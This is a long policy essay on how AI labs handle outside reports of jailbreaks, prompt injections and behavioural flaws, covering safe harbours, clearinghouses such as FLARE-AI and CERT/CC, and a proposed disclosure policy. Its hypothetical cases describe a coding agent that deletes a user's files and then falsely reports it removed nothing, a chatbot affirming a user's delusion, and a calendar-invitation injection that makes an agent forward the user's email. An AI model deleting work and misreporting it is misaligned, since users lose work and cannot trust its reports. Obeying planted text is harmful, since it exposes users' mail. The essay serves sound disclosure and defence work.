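Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a brief by some of the same researchers, repeated that none of seven leading developers offered comprehensive protection. It relied on the 2024 paper's review of company policies, so it doesn't show whether those policies had changed since then. By late 2026, the labs had gone further in some respects. OpenAI had its wider safe harbour, Google had an appeals process, and both OpenAI and Anthropic were inviting some researchers to attack their safeguards for money. But neither Anthropic nor Google had published a general promise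 to protect people who test models for jailbreaks on their own initiative.

### HackerOne's ready-made promise

In January 2026, HackerOne offered companies a standard text, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor. A company that adopts it promises not to take legal action over good-faith AI research on its systems. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* also commits the company not to report the researcher for such work, and exempts her from any terms of service or usage rules that would interfere with it. If a third party sues her over authorised research, the company will support her. HackerOne defines AI research to include probing for unwanted outputs and ways around safeguards, so its text covers much of what Anthropic's safe harbour excludes.

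HackerOne also argues in its guidance that a company shouldn't decide by itself whether someone acted in good faith. The two sides should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common standards. Under the guidance, a company also can't withdraw the protection afterwards because of a disagreement.

The safe harbour covers only systems that the adopting company owns or controls, so a researcher who tests a shop's chatbot might not be protected from the lab whose model the shop uses. It also doesn't change a programme's scope, so a company can protect people who look for jailbreaks and still refuse to pay them. HackerOne (2026) doesn't mention suspensions in its summary of what companies promise. Exempting a researcher from the usage rules should remove the usual reason for banning her, but an explicit promise not to suspend her account would be safer.

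It's not clear that any leading AI lab has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbour. HackerOne named Anthropic as a customer when it announced the safe harbour, but named no company that had signed up. On the disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed on 7 May, HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research was switched on, but the setting for the AI one was blank. This may mean very little, because HackerOne switches on the security version by default and leaves companies to choose the AI version. OpenAI's bounties run on Bugcrowd and Google runs its own, so neither would get the text through its existing platform, though both could copy the wording.

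In the same programme, Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which HackerOne's guidance advises against. A researcher who relied on the safe harbour badge would have had to guess whether Anthropic's clause or HackerOne's guidance applied.

### What the law adds

In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. Its policy defines this as testing, investigating or correcting "a security flaw or vulnerability" in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results mainly to improve security or safety. Our finder's work on the leaked conversations easily fits this definition. A jailbreak might fit, depending on whether prosecutors consider it a security flaw. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, notes in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry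 framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. HackerOne had asked the department for clearer guidance and, having received none, proposed its own framework.

The policy binds federal prosecutors but not companies that want to sue, and a later administration could withdraw it. A lab's safe harbour can provide some of the missing protection. The CFAA is about access without authorisation, so a lab's written statement that it authorised the research would make a prosecutor's case much harder.

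Some tests are illegal no matter who authorises them. Longpre and colleagues warn that just asking a model for certain content, especially images or video, can be a crime in some places, even for research. They want governments to issue guidance on this kind of testing and, where appropriate, create safe harbours for it.

Researchers also tried to change copyright law. Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers requests for exemptions from Section 1201, and one request in 2024 covered research on AI safety and trustworthiness. Klyman and colleagues, the Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner supported it. The Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, rejected it that October. The Copyright Office had concluded that researchers' difficulties came mainly from the companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

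The researchers lost, but the reasoning partly supports their other proposal. If the main obstacle is that a company can close a researcher's account, permission to get around copyright protections won't remove it. Klyman and colleagues had warned that an exemption wouldn't be enough, because researchers could still face claims under the CFAA.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, offers stronger protection, but to a smaller group. It is voluntary, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed it. For the most advanced models, signatories agree to give independent external evaluators free access, and not to retaliate against them legally or technically for testing a model or publishing the results. Technical retaliation would presumably include suspending an account. The evaluators must meet conditions such as respecting users' data and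 following the company's disclosure procedure. Signatories also set the criteria for choosing these evaluators, so the code does little for our finder, who came across her three problems on her own.

### Would a broad promise shelter criminals?

Labs understandably worry about promising too much. Someone planning an attack and someone testing a safeguard may type the same prompts, and the lab can't see their reasons. If a lab promised never to suspend researchers, criminals would claim to be researchers.

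Klyman and colleagues reply that safety testing adds no risk, because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway and a safe harbour protects only people who follow strict rules. The claim that testing adds no risk goes too far, since a tester who succeeds with a biology jailbreak may end up with dangerous instructions on her laptop, and someone could steal them. The point about strict rules is stronger. Protection depends on how a person behaved, so a criminal who never reported the flaw couldn't claim it. But he might send in a report after the lab caught him and say he had been planning to all along.

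Registering research in advance would make that trick harder. Longpre and colleagues sketch a scheme in which a researcher tells the lab who she is, where she works, which account she will use, which forbidden topics she will test and when. If the lab's monitoring flags an unregistered account, the lab can suspend it. For a registered account, staff first check whether the researcher belongs to a recognised institution, whether her prompts match her plan, and whether she has broken the disclosure rules. If they still have doubts, they can suspend her account and contact her institution.

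Labs could also let universities or non-profits vet researchers. Each institution would give its own researchers access through keys that the lab could trace, and would be responsible for any misuse. This would spare the lab much of the work and make it harder for the lab to favour friendly researchers. Meta has already shared social media data through the University of Michigan in a similar way. But a key that protects its user from suspension would be worth stealing, so the lab would want to watch for unusual activity. The lab could also leave its filters on for these researchers and promise only not to punish them, which would suit researchers testing the filters.

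Both schemes favour people with institutional backing. Our finder has none that we know of, and many people who find jailbreaks don't either. Some of them use pseudonyms. Registration also can't help someone who notices a flaw by chance and investigates it that evening, before registering.

An independent appeal would serve banned researchers better. Longpre and colleagues suggest that an impartial reviewer decide by published criteria within about 30 days. That is a long time to go without an account you need for work, but the lab could settle many cases faster by comparing its logs with the researcher's report. If she stopped once she had enough to prove the flaw and wrote to the lab the next morning, her account should be easy to restore.

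## Who should be told when a flaw affects several labs?

Every lab whose model has the flaw should be told, preferably at the same time, because attackers who read a published account can try it on any model that hasn't been fixed. The finder usually has to contact each lab herself. CERT/CC can do this for her, as it did with the jailbreak that worked on eight services, but it may not have enough staff to do it often. The leading American labs also share jailbreaks among themselves, through an arrangement that outsiders can't use or inspect.

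### One jailbreak, four reports

Suppose our finder learns that her jailbreak works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI. To tell all four companies, she would need OpenAI's feedback form, one of Anthropic's two email addresses, the reporting function in Google's product and SpaceXAI's safety address. None of them has promised to answer such a report by a particular date.

Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) point out in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that a finder might want to tell a dozen organisations about a flaw, and that filling in the forms could take a day or more. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reporting systems and found that the forms had between seven and 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, its version, the user's location and how the user reached the model, since the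 same model may sit behind a website and inside another company's product. Of these details, most forms collect only the model's name. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the finder has published the flaw or is about to, which affects how urgent it is.

Anthropic's cyber channel lets people warn other labs, but the NDAs for the biology programmes may not. If her jailbreak works for biology, she could check that telling all four labs wouldn't disqualify her from the reward, then tell them through channels that don't require an NDA before she signs anything.

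She also has to choose a publication date that suits four labs. Suppose they need 2, 5, 10 and 40 days to block the jailbreak after learning of it. If she tells only the fastest and publishes on day 3, the other three find out at the same time as the attackers. If she tells all four and publishes on day 30, only the slowest is still exposed, for ten days. Waiting until day 40 would expose nobody, but the slowest lab would then determine when the other labs' customers heard about the problem. An outside coordinator could set one date for all of them.

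### The 2025 proposal

In their 2025 paper, Longpre and colleagues, 34 authors in all, proposed a standard report that a finder could send to any company, rules for researchers, and a centre to pass reports on. Longpre and Appel list what the report would contain:

- the system affected
- timestamps
- a description of the flaw and how to reproduce it
- the policies it violates
- tags that help the recipient decide what to fix first
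- for flaws in a model's outputs, how often the bad output appears across relevant prompts

The proposed rules of engagement would tell researchers how to behave while testing. A company would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that a researcher had broken them. This is more generous than Anthropic's safe harbour, under which Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith.

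The Disclosure Coordination Center would handle flaws that transfer from one model to another. It would send each report to everyone who could help fix the flaw, including the model's developer, suppliers of training data, websites that host models, and companies that build apps on them. People who find flaws often can't do this themselves, because companies don't always reveal whose model their product uses. The public would be told last, after a delay. The center would also set the publication date for sensitive flaws and handle requests for more time.

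The authors came from 24 organisations, including Google, Microsoft, HackerOne and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which runs CERT/CC. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among them.

### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Several of the same researchers then built FLARE-AI, an open-source website that does part of the centre's job. It was released on 1 July 2026 and lets anyone write one report and address it to many recipients. Its four lead authors are from MIT, Northeastern, Harvard and Hugging Face. They consulted 49 experts at 32 organisations, this time including people at OpenAI and Anthropic.

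A reporter first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the site directs her to the authorities and doesn't accept the report, because even possessing or submitting the evidence may be illegal. Otherwise she fills in between six and 30 fields, depending on her earlier answers and how much detail she wants to give. The site turns her answers into a file that other organisations' software can read, and suggests recipients based on the models she named. She can choose among them, or download the file and send it herself.

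FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, so our finder could use it for all three of her discoveries. The recipients still apply their own rules on scope, so a lab that doesn't pay for jailbreaks won't pay for one reported through FLARE-AI.

If she selects CERT/CC, her report goes into its case-handling platform, VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, experts from CERT/CC and the institute's AI security incident team then review it. If they think disclosure is warranted, they arrange it with the affected developers and with companies that build on their models. The experts can also give the flaw a CVE ID and publish a notice about it. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads the AI team and advised the project, says that someone who spots a problem in one model usually isn't checking for it in other vendors' products, which her colleagues can do.

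Our finder could also use the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC)'s Vulnerability Reporting Form instead of FLARE-AI, and could do so under a pseudonym. CERT/CC gives vendors a reporter's contact details unless she asks it not to. If she creates an account before submitting, she can follow the case.

CISA used to manage its own cases in VINCE. It opened a separate platform, VINCE-NT, on 17 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Upgrades Vulnerability Reporting Platform with More Automation* (2026), and since 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act has had to report there. FLARE-AI's makers connected it to VINCE before the split, so someone who wants both CERT/CC and CISA involved may now have to file twice, although FLARE-AI was meant to remove that kind of repeated work.

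There is little evidence yet of how well FLARE-AI works. At its launch, Zhu and colleagues called it a demo and said that only a few organisations were receiving reports through it. Security researchers had tested prototypes by reporting real flaws they had found earlier, and their complaints led to clearer wording on the form. These tests couldn't show whether labs fix flaws any sooner, a question Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

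### What the labs tell each other

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit supported by the AI industry. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI (Meserole, 2026). In March 2025 they all signed an agreement to share information about risks from the most advanced models. The forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers: flaws in models, including jailbreaks; threats, such as people trying to manipulate a model or get unauthorised access to it; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with CBRN weapons.

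Sharing among Frontier Model Forum members is voluntary and confidential. The Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and improved their safeguards as a result. The Forum has also used the shared information to write guidance on prompts about biology and hacking that could serve good or bad purposes. The update doesn't give figures for how many jailbreaks members shared or how quickly they fixed them.

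Longpre and colleagues, by contrast, found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw. Both accounts can be true, because outsiders wouldn't see a confidential exchange. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it.

The Forum describes no way for outsiders to submit a flaw. If our finder reported her jailbreak to Anthropic, Anthropic could pass it to OpenAI and Google, but she wouldn't know whether it had. SpaceXAI isn't a member, so it might not be told. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other companies that build advanced models. That could include SpaceXAI, but it wouldn't give independent researchers a way to submit flaws.

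### The government's clearinghouse

In July 2026, the US government opened Gold Eagle, which it officially describes as an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". It deals with flaws in software, many of them found by AI. President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told the Treasury to set up the clearinghouse with other agencies. Its tasks are to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities, confirm that they are real, and help distribute patches. The order doesn't mention jailbreaks or behavioural flaws.

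Our finder's leaked conversations might therefore qualify, but her jailbreak probably wouldn't. Outsiders can submit reports, and the channel for this at launch was VINCE. Gold Eagle screens out duplicates and invalid reports, and any report that meets the requirements for coordinated disclosure becomes a case for CISA, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* aims for the agency, the vendor and the reporter to publish at the same time, so the public should eventually see the results of individual cases.

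The clearinghouse's overall performance is harder to judge. Officials wouldn't name the companies taking part (Gold, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, CNN, 2026). Katie Moussouris, in Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), urges the government to record a baseline now, "or nobody will ever know if this helped".

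Anthropic has said it will take part in the clearinghouse. As the export controls on Fable 5 ended, it separately promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks it identifies. Officials may therefore learn about a serious jailbreak of Claude, but that promise does not require them or Anthropic to warn another lab.

### An independent clearinghouse for jailbreaks

Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed in August 2026 that a third party take over the whole job. Their clearinghouse would have four functions:

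- **Taking in reports.** It would accept jailbreaks from users and researchers all year round, check who the submitters are, and bind them only to narrow NDAs.
- **Grading them.** It would apply one severity rubric, written with input from all the leading labs, and ask outside specialists to confirm that apparently dangerous answers really are dangerous.
- **Coordinating the fix.** It would notify every affected lab and the relevant government bodies at the same moment, under a limited embargo. It would also help labs share remedies, for example by hosting data for training filters.
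- **Rewarding and publishing.** After the embargo, it would help finders publish under their own names, pay them from a bounty that participating labs fund, and release statistics on each model.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an institution modelled on CERT/CC, with the addition of common grades, payments and statistics. FLARE-AI, which they call a first step towards this institution, could receive the reports.

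Such a body would collect working jailbreaks for every leading model, and criminals and foreign governments would want to steal them. Moussouris raises the same problem with Gold Eagle in Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, calling a central store of unpatched flaws a "bug jackpot". Longpre and colleagues acknowledge this danger and designed FLARE-AI to store no reports by default. That works for a tool that only passes reports on, but a body that grades jailbreaks and hosts training data has to keep some reports.

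The clearinghouse could still limit what a thief could steal by deleting a model's answers about a pathogen once specialists have graded them, since nobody needs them after that. A prompt loses much of its value once every affected lab has blocked it. The worst theft would be of jailbreaks still under embargo, which is another reason to keep embargoes short. Moussouris advises controlling access strictly and planning for a break-in.

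### Who would join, and who would pay?

Labs might refuse to take part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that members would hear about more flaws before anyone exploited them, learn from one another's fixes, and face fewer embarrassing surprises. They also expect liability and regulation to push labs to engage. This seems to conflict with their suspicion that fear of liability makes labs ignore reports, but both could be true, since a lab may prefer not to know about a flaw until somebody else is certain to publish it, and then prefer to have fixed it.

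The clearinghouse could warn a lab without its consent. CERT/CC published its 2025 notice even though most of the companies had given no statement. A deadline gives a lab that ignores the warning a reason to reconsider. But nobody can force a lab to fund bounties, accept an outsider's grades or share its training data, so without the labs' cooperation the clearinghouse would do little more than CERT/CC already does, and on a narrower subject.

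Finders might not use a clearinghouse either. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security firm Chainguard, doubts that anyone will think of the government's clearinghouse as the first place to report a vulnerability, but he expects people to turn to it when they know a flaw needs national coordination. That might suit a jailbreak clearinghouse, because it could leave flaws in a single model to that model's lab and spend its time on flaws that affect several companies' models.

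Even that would take expert staff. Moussouris says that CERT/CC can't fund enough analysts to handle a programme of Gold Eagle's size, and Cybersecurity Dive warns that reports could wait weeks or months for review. Lorenc thinks AI has made it much easier to tell real software flaws from false ones. But while software can often check whether a program crashes, it takes a biologist to judge whether instructions for a pathogen would work. Few biologists have both the right expertise and the clearance to see such instructions.

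Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that labs pay for the bounties. Anthropic and Microsoft already fund something similar, the Linux Foundation's Akrites programme for handling vulnerabilities in open-source software. But this clearinghouse would also publish how badly its funders' safeguards had failed. Labs could commit to fixed fees several years ahead, so that none could cut its payment after a bad grade. Government money would avoid that conflict, but the clearinghouse could then face budget cuts, and officials might use its findings against a lab they disliked, which is a real worry after Fable 5.

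Foreign developers are a harder case. All six members of the Forum are American, and a Chinese lab might not trust a clearinghouse that informs the US government of every flaw. American officials might object to sending a Chinese lab a working technique for getting cyberattack help from American models. CERT/CC did at least get a reply from DeepSeek in 2025. The clearinghouse could tell a foreign lab which of its models failed but withhold the prompt until the other labs had blocked it, though this would leave the foreign lab's users exposed for longer.

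With open-weight models, the clearinghouse would also have to reach the companies that run their own copies. Hugging Face, which helped build FLARE-AI, could warn many of them. But details sent privately to hundreds of small companies would probably leak, so the clearinghouse might do better to give the largest hosts a few days' notice and then publish a warning that leaves out the prompt.

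## What would clear guidance say?

Clear guidance would tell people who find a flaw whether the lab wants a report, where to send it, when to expect an answer and what they may publish. It could fit on one page. Most of what it needs to say already appears in some lab's policy or in a public template, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not yet combined these pieces into guidance that covers every kind of model issue.

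### What the existing templates offer

The international standard on disclosure is a weak starting point because it leaves most of the useful parts of a policy up to the company. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Security techniques — Vulnerability disclosure* (2018) requires a policy to contain only one specific thing, a preferred way to make contact. It recommends covering scope, the contents of a report, communication and publication, and treats legal considerations and a disclosure timeline as optional. A lab could apparently meet the requirements with just an email address. ISO/IEC reviewed the standard in 2024 and left it unchanged.

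The US government asks more of its own agencies. CISA's *Binding Operational Directive 20-01* (2020) requires each agency to publish what people may test, how to report a vulnerability and when to expect an acknowledgement. Agencies must accept anonymous reports and can't limit testing to people they have vetted. They can't restrict what a reporter discloses, except by asking for "a reasonably time-limited response period". An agency couldn't copy Anthropic's rule that reporters stay silent until they get written notice, because that rule has no time limit. The directive doesn't bind companies, though, and it covers only security vulnerabilities.

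CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Templates for Receivers* offers clauses that any organisation can copy. One bars the organisation from requiring an NDA before it accepts a report. Another lets the reporter publish at her discretion if the organisation declines to handle her case. That clause would help people whose jailbreak reports a lab rejects as out of scope.

According to Transluce, requirement 5.4 of the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard obliges professional evaluators to publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they find in their independent evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) lists Transluce, METR and RAND among the forum's founders and notes that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions of the standard. An evaluator can hardly follow its disclosure policy if a lab's contract forbids all disclosure, so labs should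 accept any evaluator's policy that is at least as careful as their own.

Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) write in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* that under AEF-1, evaluators should also have enough access, computing power and time, and control over how they present their results. They point out that AEF-1 assumes the evaluator already has sufficient access. It therefore does little for our finder, who is just a customer.

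Barton-Cooper and Gleave come closest to describing what a lab's page should contain. They ask labs to do four things now:

- narrow their NDAs
- publish a severity rubric, ideally with an independent appeal
- keep reporting channels open all year for a wide range of harms
- routinely share jailbreak data and remedies with other labs

The fourth is mostly a matter between labs, but the other three could go straight into a policy.

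### A one-page policy

The policy below combines these sources. Its deadlines are judgement calls, and a lab could reasonably choose slightly different ones.

| Issue | How to report it | What to send | Publish at once | Publish later | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security vulnerability, such as a way to read other users' conversations | Main form | Steps that reproduce it, tested on your own accounts | That you have reported a vulnerability | A warning after 30 days; full details after the fix or after 90 days | Other people's data |
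| Prompt injection that turns an agent against its user | Main form | The planted text, what the agent did, and how often the attack worked | That you have reported a prompt injection | A warning after 30 days; full details after the fix or after 90 days | Other people's data |
| Harmful action by an agent that nobody attacked | Main form | Your instructions, the permissions you gave, and the log | Everything else | – | Other people's data |
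| Behavioural flaw, such as agreeing with delusions | Main form | The conversation, and how often it happens if you know | Everything else | – | Other people's private information |
| Jailbreak that gives real help with cyberattacks, fraud or similar harm | Main form | The prompt and the range of requests it works on | That you have reported a jailbreak | A general account after the fix or after 60 days; the prompt after the fix, if an independent reviewer agrees | Harmful answers |
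| Jailbreak that gives real help with CBRN weapons | Secure upload, linked from the form | The prompt, the topics it works on, and one redacted answer | That you have reported a jailbreak | A general account, without the method, after the fix or after 60 days | Prompts, answers and test questions |
| Jailbreak that yields only rude language or easily found facts | Thumbs-down button | Nothing more | Everything | – | – |

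The remaining terms apply to every report made through the form or the secure upload:

- You don't have to give your name or sign an NDA. The form shows whether we pay for this type of issue before you send anything.
- We will acknowledge your report within three business days, or one for CBRN jailbreaks. Within ten business days we will tell you whether we accept it, how severe we think it is, and why.
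- Deadlines run from the day you first contact us. If attackers are already using the flaw, you may publish a warning immediately.
- You may tell other affected labs, CERT/CC or a responsible government body at any time, through their private reporting channels.
- If we reject your report, you may immediately publish whatever the table would let you publish later.
- If you disagree with our severity rating or with a limit on publication, you may appeal to an independent reviewer.
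- We won't sue you or suspend your account for research that follows these rules.

### Why these terms?

The rows describe what happened because a reporter knows that, but may not know whether a lab calls it safety or security. OpenAI already handles part of this problem well by letting its Safety Bug Bounty and Security Bug Bounty teams pass reports to each other, so someone who picks the wrong programme doesn't have to start again. A single form would extend this to jailbreaks and behavioural flaws. In its guidance, CISA also tells agencies to handle reports that arrive by email or social media. It says reporting a flaw "ought to be easier" than tweeting about it, which is a good test for any form.

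The lab doesn't want reports of the jailbreaks in the last row, because they take time to read and reveal almost nothing about serious misuse. It also has no good reason to keep these jailbreaks secret.

The evidence a lab asks for has to suit the person likely to be reporting. A security researcher can write steps that an engineer can follow, but someone worried about a relative's conversations can't be expected to run 200 tests.

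The three-business-day limit for acknowledging a report comes from CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, and Anthropic promises the same for security vulnerabilities. The promise of a decision within ten business days matters more, because an automatic message would satisfy the acknowledgement limit. Barton-Cooper received only an automatic message from xAI.

Publication happens in two steps so that users can learn they are at risk before a fix is ready. The warning describes what could happen and how to avoid it, but leaves out the steps of the attack. Thirty days is the limit Anthropic set for serious bugs it finds in other people's software, and 90 days is OpenAI's target for authorising publication. The limit for jailbreaks is 60 days, the same as Transluce's, because the public can do less to protect itself after a warning. The time limits run from first contact, as in CERT/CC's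 *Choosing a Disclosure Policy*, so a lab can't gain time by leaving a report unopened.

The list of things that people may never publish is short. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly says that the default for evaluations should be "to maximize transparency". A lab should have to justify each restriction.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that appeals go to an independent expert, who would grade the jailbreak against the lab's published rubric. The lab could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and it would have to include these cases in its published statistics. The lab would keep control of its product, but the public could see if it habitually graded jailbreaks low. Someone reporting a behavioural flaw rarely needs an appeal, since she is free to publish her evidence and let others judge.

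### A chatbot encourages a delusion

Suppose a man opens the chatbot account he shares with his sister and finds that the chatbot has been agreeing with her belief that the neighbours can hear her thoughts. Getting help for her comes before any report. The reporting form should say that staff may take days to read his report and that he should call a crisis line or emergency services if she is in danger.

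He then pastes in the conversation, removes names, and adds the date and the model if he can see it. He doesn't need to show how often this happens. He would probably give up if the form required a figure like our finder's 12 endorsements in 200 test conversations, though the lab would learn far more from it.

He may describe the problem publicly that day, but he needs his sister's permission to publish her conversation because it is her private information. The lab may reply that it couldn't reproduce the answers or that it considers them supportive, but neither reply would oblige him to keep quiet.

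### An agent deletes files and denies it

A developer asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder. The agent deletes a week of her work, then reports that it removed nothing.

She sends the lab her instructions, the permissions she gave the agent, the agent's report and the log of the commands it ran. The log is essential because the agent's report is part of the fault. She can publish at once, and other developers who read about it can back up their files.

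First, though, she should check what the agent had been reading. If it had opened a web page or a file from a stranger just before the deletion, text planted there may have caused the deletion. In that case, she should report the deletion as a possible prompt injection and hold back the details from publication.

Under Anthropic's current bounty, the answer would depend partly on her settings. Anthropic says that Claude Code can modify every file in the current folder when a user lets it accept edits automatically, and that this is the user's responsibility, not a vulnerability. That seems fair for the deletion, but a user who accepts edits automatically hasn't agreed to a false report of them. The false report would presumably count as a problem with the model's responses, which Anthropic takes by email. Anthropic might pay her $100 if her submission led it to document a security risk. OpenAI's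 Safety Bug Bounty accepts potentially harmful actions by agents if the harm is plausible and material, so she might do better there.

### A researcher finds a prompt injection

A researcher hides text in a calendar invitation, and an agent that reads it forwards the user's email to the researcher. The attack works in 14 of 40 attempts on his own accounts, or 35%. That is below OpenAI's 50% threshold, but the model policy sets no minimum.

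Suppose he reports it on Monday 1 March 2027. The lab should acknowledge the report by Thursday. On the first day, he can also tell other labs whose agents read calendars, without waiting to see whether the first lab accepts his report.

If the lab blocks the attack on 20 March, he can publish everything. Otherwise, on 31 March he can warn people that invitations can make the agent forward their email, and advise them to disconnect it from their calendars. He keeps the planted text private until the lab blocks the attack or until 30 May, whichever comes first.

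### A specialist finds a biology jailbreak

A virologist finds a universal jailbreak that gets a model to give detailed answers about dangerous pathogens. Unlike most reporters, she knows enough to tell that the answers are accurate.

She sends the prompt through the secure upload, along with a list of the topics it works on and one answer with the dangerous parts removed. The lab's specialists can produce the rest. She shouldn't collect more answers to strengthen her case, and she should delete the ones she has once the lab confirms the problem. She can send the prompt privately to other affected labs and to a government body straight away.

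She has signed nothing, but if she also wants the lab's test questions, free access to a model or a chance at a reward, the lab can reasonably ask her to sign an NDA that covers prompts, answers and questions. If the lab calls her finding minor, another biologist can grade it under the same confidentiality terms.

If the lab blocks the jailbreak after 25 days, she can then say publicly that she got past the biology safeguards, how many topics the jailbreak worked on, and that the fix took 25 days. If the lab still has no fix on day 60, she can publish a similar account and say that the problem remains.

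### Which lines do labs already meet?

Anthropic meets more of these lines than its rivals do, but mostly in its channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. That channel doesn't require an NDA, and Anthropic has published a draft severity scale for it and a list of the tasks Fable's filters should block. Anthropic's biology programme uses an internal rubric that reporters can't see.

Anthropic and OpenAI now both take biology reports all year, at least from people they accept. This is an improvement at OpenAI, whose *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) covered a single model. Google comes closest to clear guidance on publication, because it asks only for reasonable notice.

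None of the three labs promises to answer reports of jailbreaks or behavioural flaws by a fixed date, or offers an independent appeal against a severity rating. None sets a date after which someone who has reported a flaw may publish without the lab's agreement, although Google's "reasonable notice" implies one. Neither biology programme's public terms allow participants to describe a jailbreak without permission, even after it has been fixed. These promises would be easy to write down, so the labs probably leave them out more to keep control than to save effort.

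### Does a detailed scope help attackers?

A list of what a lab wants reported could show attackers what the lab doesn't guard against. Anthropic's list for Fable is the best test of this risk so far. In it, Anthropic says that its cyber filters don't cover fraud, solving CAPTCHAs or cheating in games. It adds that separate filters block some of these activities and that it considers others harmless, but it doesn't specify which are which. An attacker would still have to try them to find out, and he could have done that without the list.

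A lab can reduce the risk further by describing harms instead of defences. "Tell us if the model helps someone write ransomware" reveals nothing about how the filters work. A filter's threshold and the wording it misses are more sensitive, and a reporter doesn't need to know either.

A rubric for biology is harder to publish safely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want it to have enough detail for a specialist to tell whether a finding qualifies as severe. A lab could publish the levels with harmless examples and keep private the model answers it uses for grading. Specialists might complain that they can't predict a grade without seeing those answers, and the lab might reply that the answers are what an attacker wants. An independent reviewer with access to the answers would help, but wouldn't fully satisfy either side.

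### Who will read all the reports?

An easy form will attract poor reports, many of them written by AI. CISA warns that offering money can also bring in more low-quality submissions. Anthropic already requires a working demonstration for its bounty, and it may close false or theoretical reports from automated scanners or AI.

It makes sense to judge these reports by their evidence, not by who or what wrote them. Hacktron AI used Claude to find real vulnerabilities at OpenAI, so a rule against AI assistance would exclude some of the best reports along with the worst. Unlike most software companies, labs can also run a submitted prompt many times and discard it automatically if nothing happens.

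As a made-up example, suppose a lab gets 1,000 reports a month and each takes 20 minutes to read. Reading them all would take about 333 hours, or roughly two full-time jobs. If automatic checks removed 800 of them, the rest would take about 67 hours. A popular chatbot might attract far more reports, and a biologist's time is scarcer than an engineer's, but a large lab could afford much of this work.

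Automatic checks will sometimes discard a real flaw that appears only in long conversations or under unusual settings. The lab could keep discarded reports of behavioural flaws and look for patterns in them, since 50 weak reports about delusions may be better evidence of a flaw than one strong report. It could also limit how many open reports each person has, as Anthropic paces its own reports to what software maintainers can handle. Anonymous reporters can easily evade such a limit, so labs might want to require names, but Longpre and Appel recommend letting evaluators submit anonymously. A sensible compromise would be to require names only from people who want to be paid.

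Statistics would show whether the lab was keeping up with reports. CISA requires agencies to report ten figures every quarter, including the median time to a first response and the number of valid reports still open after 90 days. Labs could publish the same figures for each row of the table. Voluntary cybersecurity disclosures are often incomplete, according to research cited in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, so the format should be fixed in advance.

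Even with clear guidance, people would disagree about whether labs should pay for reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want labs to pay for jailbreak reports year-round. They cite Anthropic's earlier argument that without well-paid channels, someone might sell a jailbreak on the black market, yet they describe Anthropic's cyber channel as unpaid. A lab might answer that rewards would bring in more reports than its staff could handle. That is plausible for minor jailbreaks, but less so for ones that must pass a demanding test.

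### What if the deadline passes without a fix?

Some flaws will still be unfixed after any deadline. A lab might need months to retrain a model, and publishing the details of such a flaw on day 90 could do a lot of damage.

The two-step rule limits that damage, because only a warning comes out after 30 days. CERT/CC's template also allows earlier or later publication in special cases. A lab that needed more than 90 days could ask the reporter for an extension and show her its progress. If she refused, the template also lets them ask CERT/CC to help settle the matter.

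Many security researchers would still object that the 30-day warning is too vague for anyone to check. The lab could partly answer this objection by publicly confirming that it has received a valid report. If the lab won't, CERT/CC or an independent reviewer could confirm the flaw without revealing how it works.

Labs would probably object most to the 60-day limit for CBRN jailbreaks, because attackers would learn from even a general account that a jailbreak is worth looking for. But most attackers would assume that anyway, and a lab that hasn't stopped a known jailbreak after two months is asking the public to trust safeguards it knows don't work.
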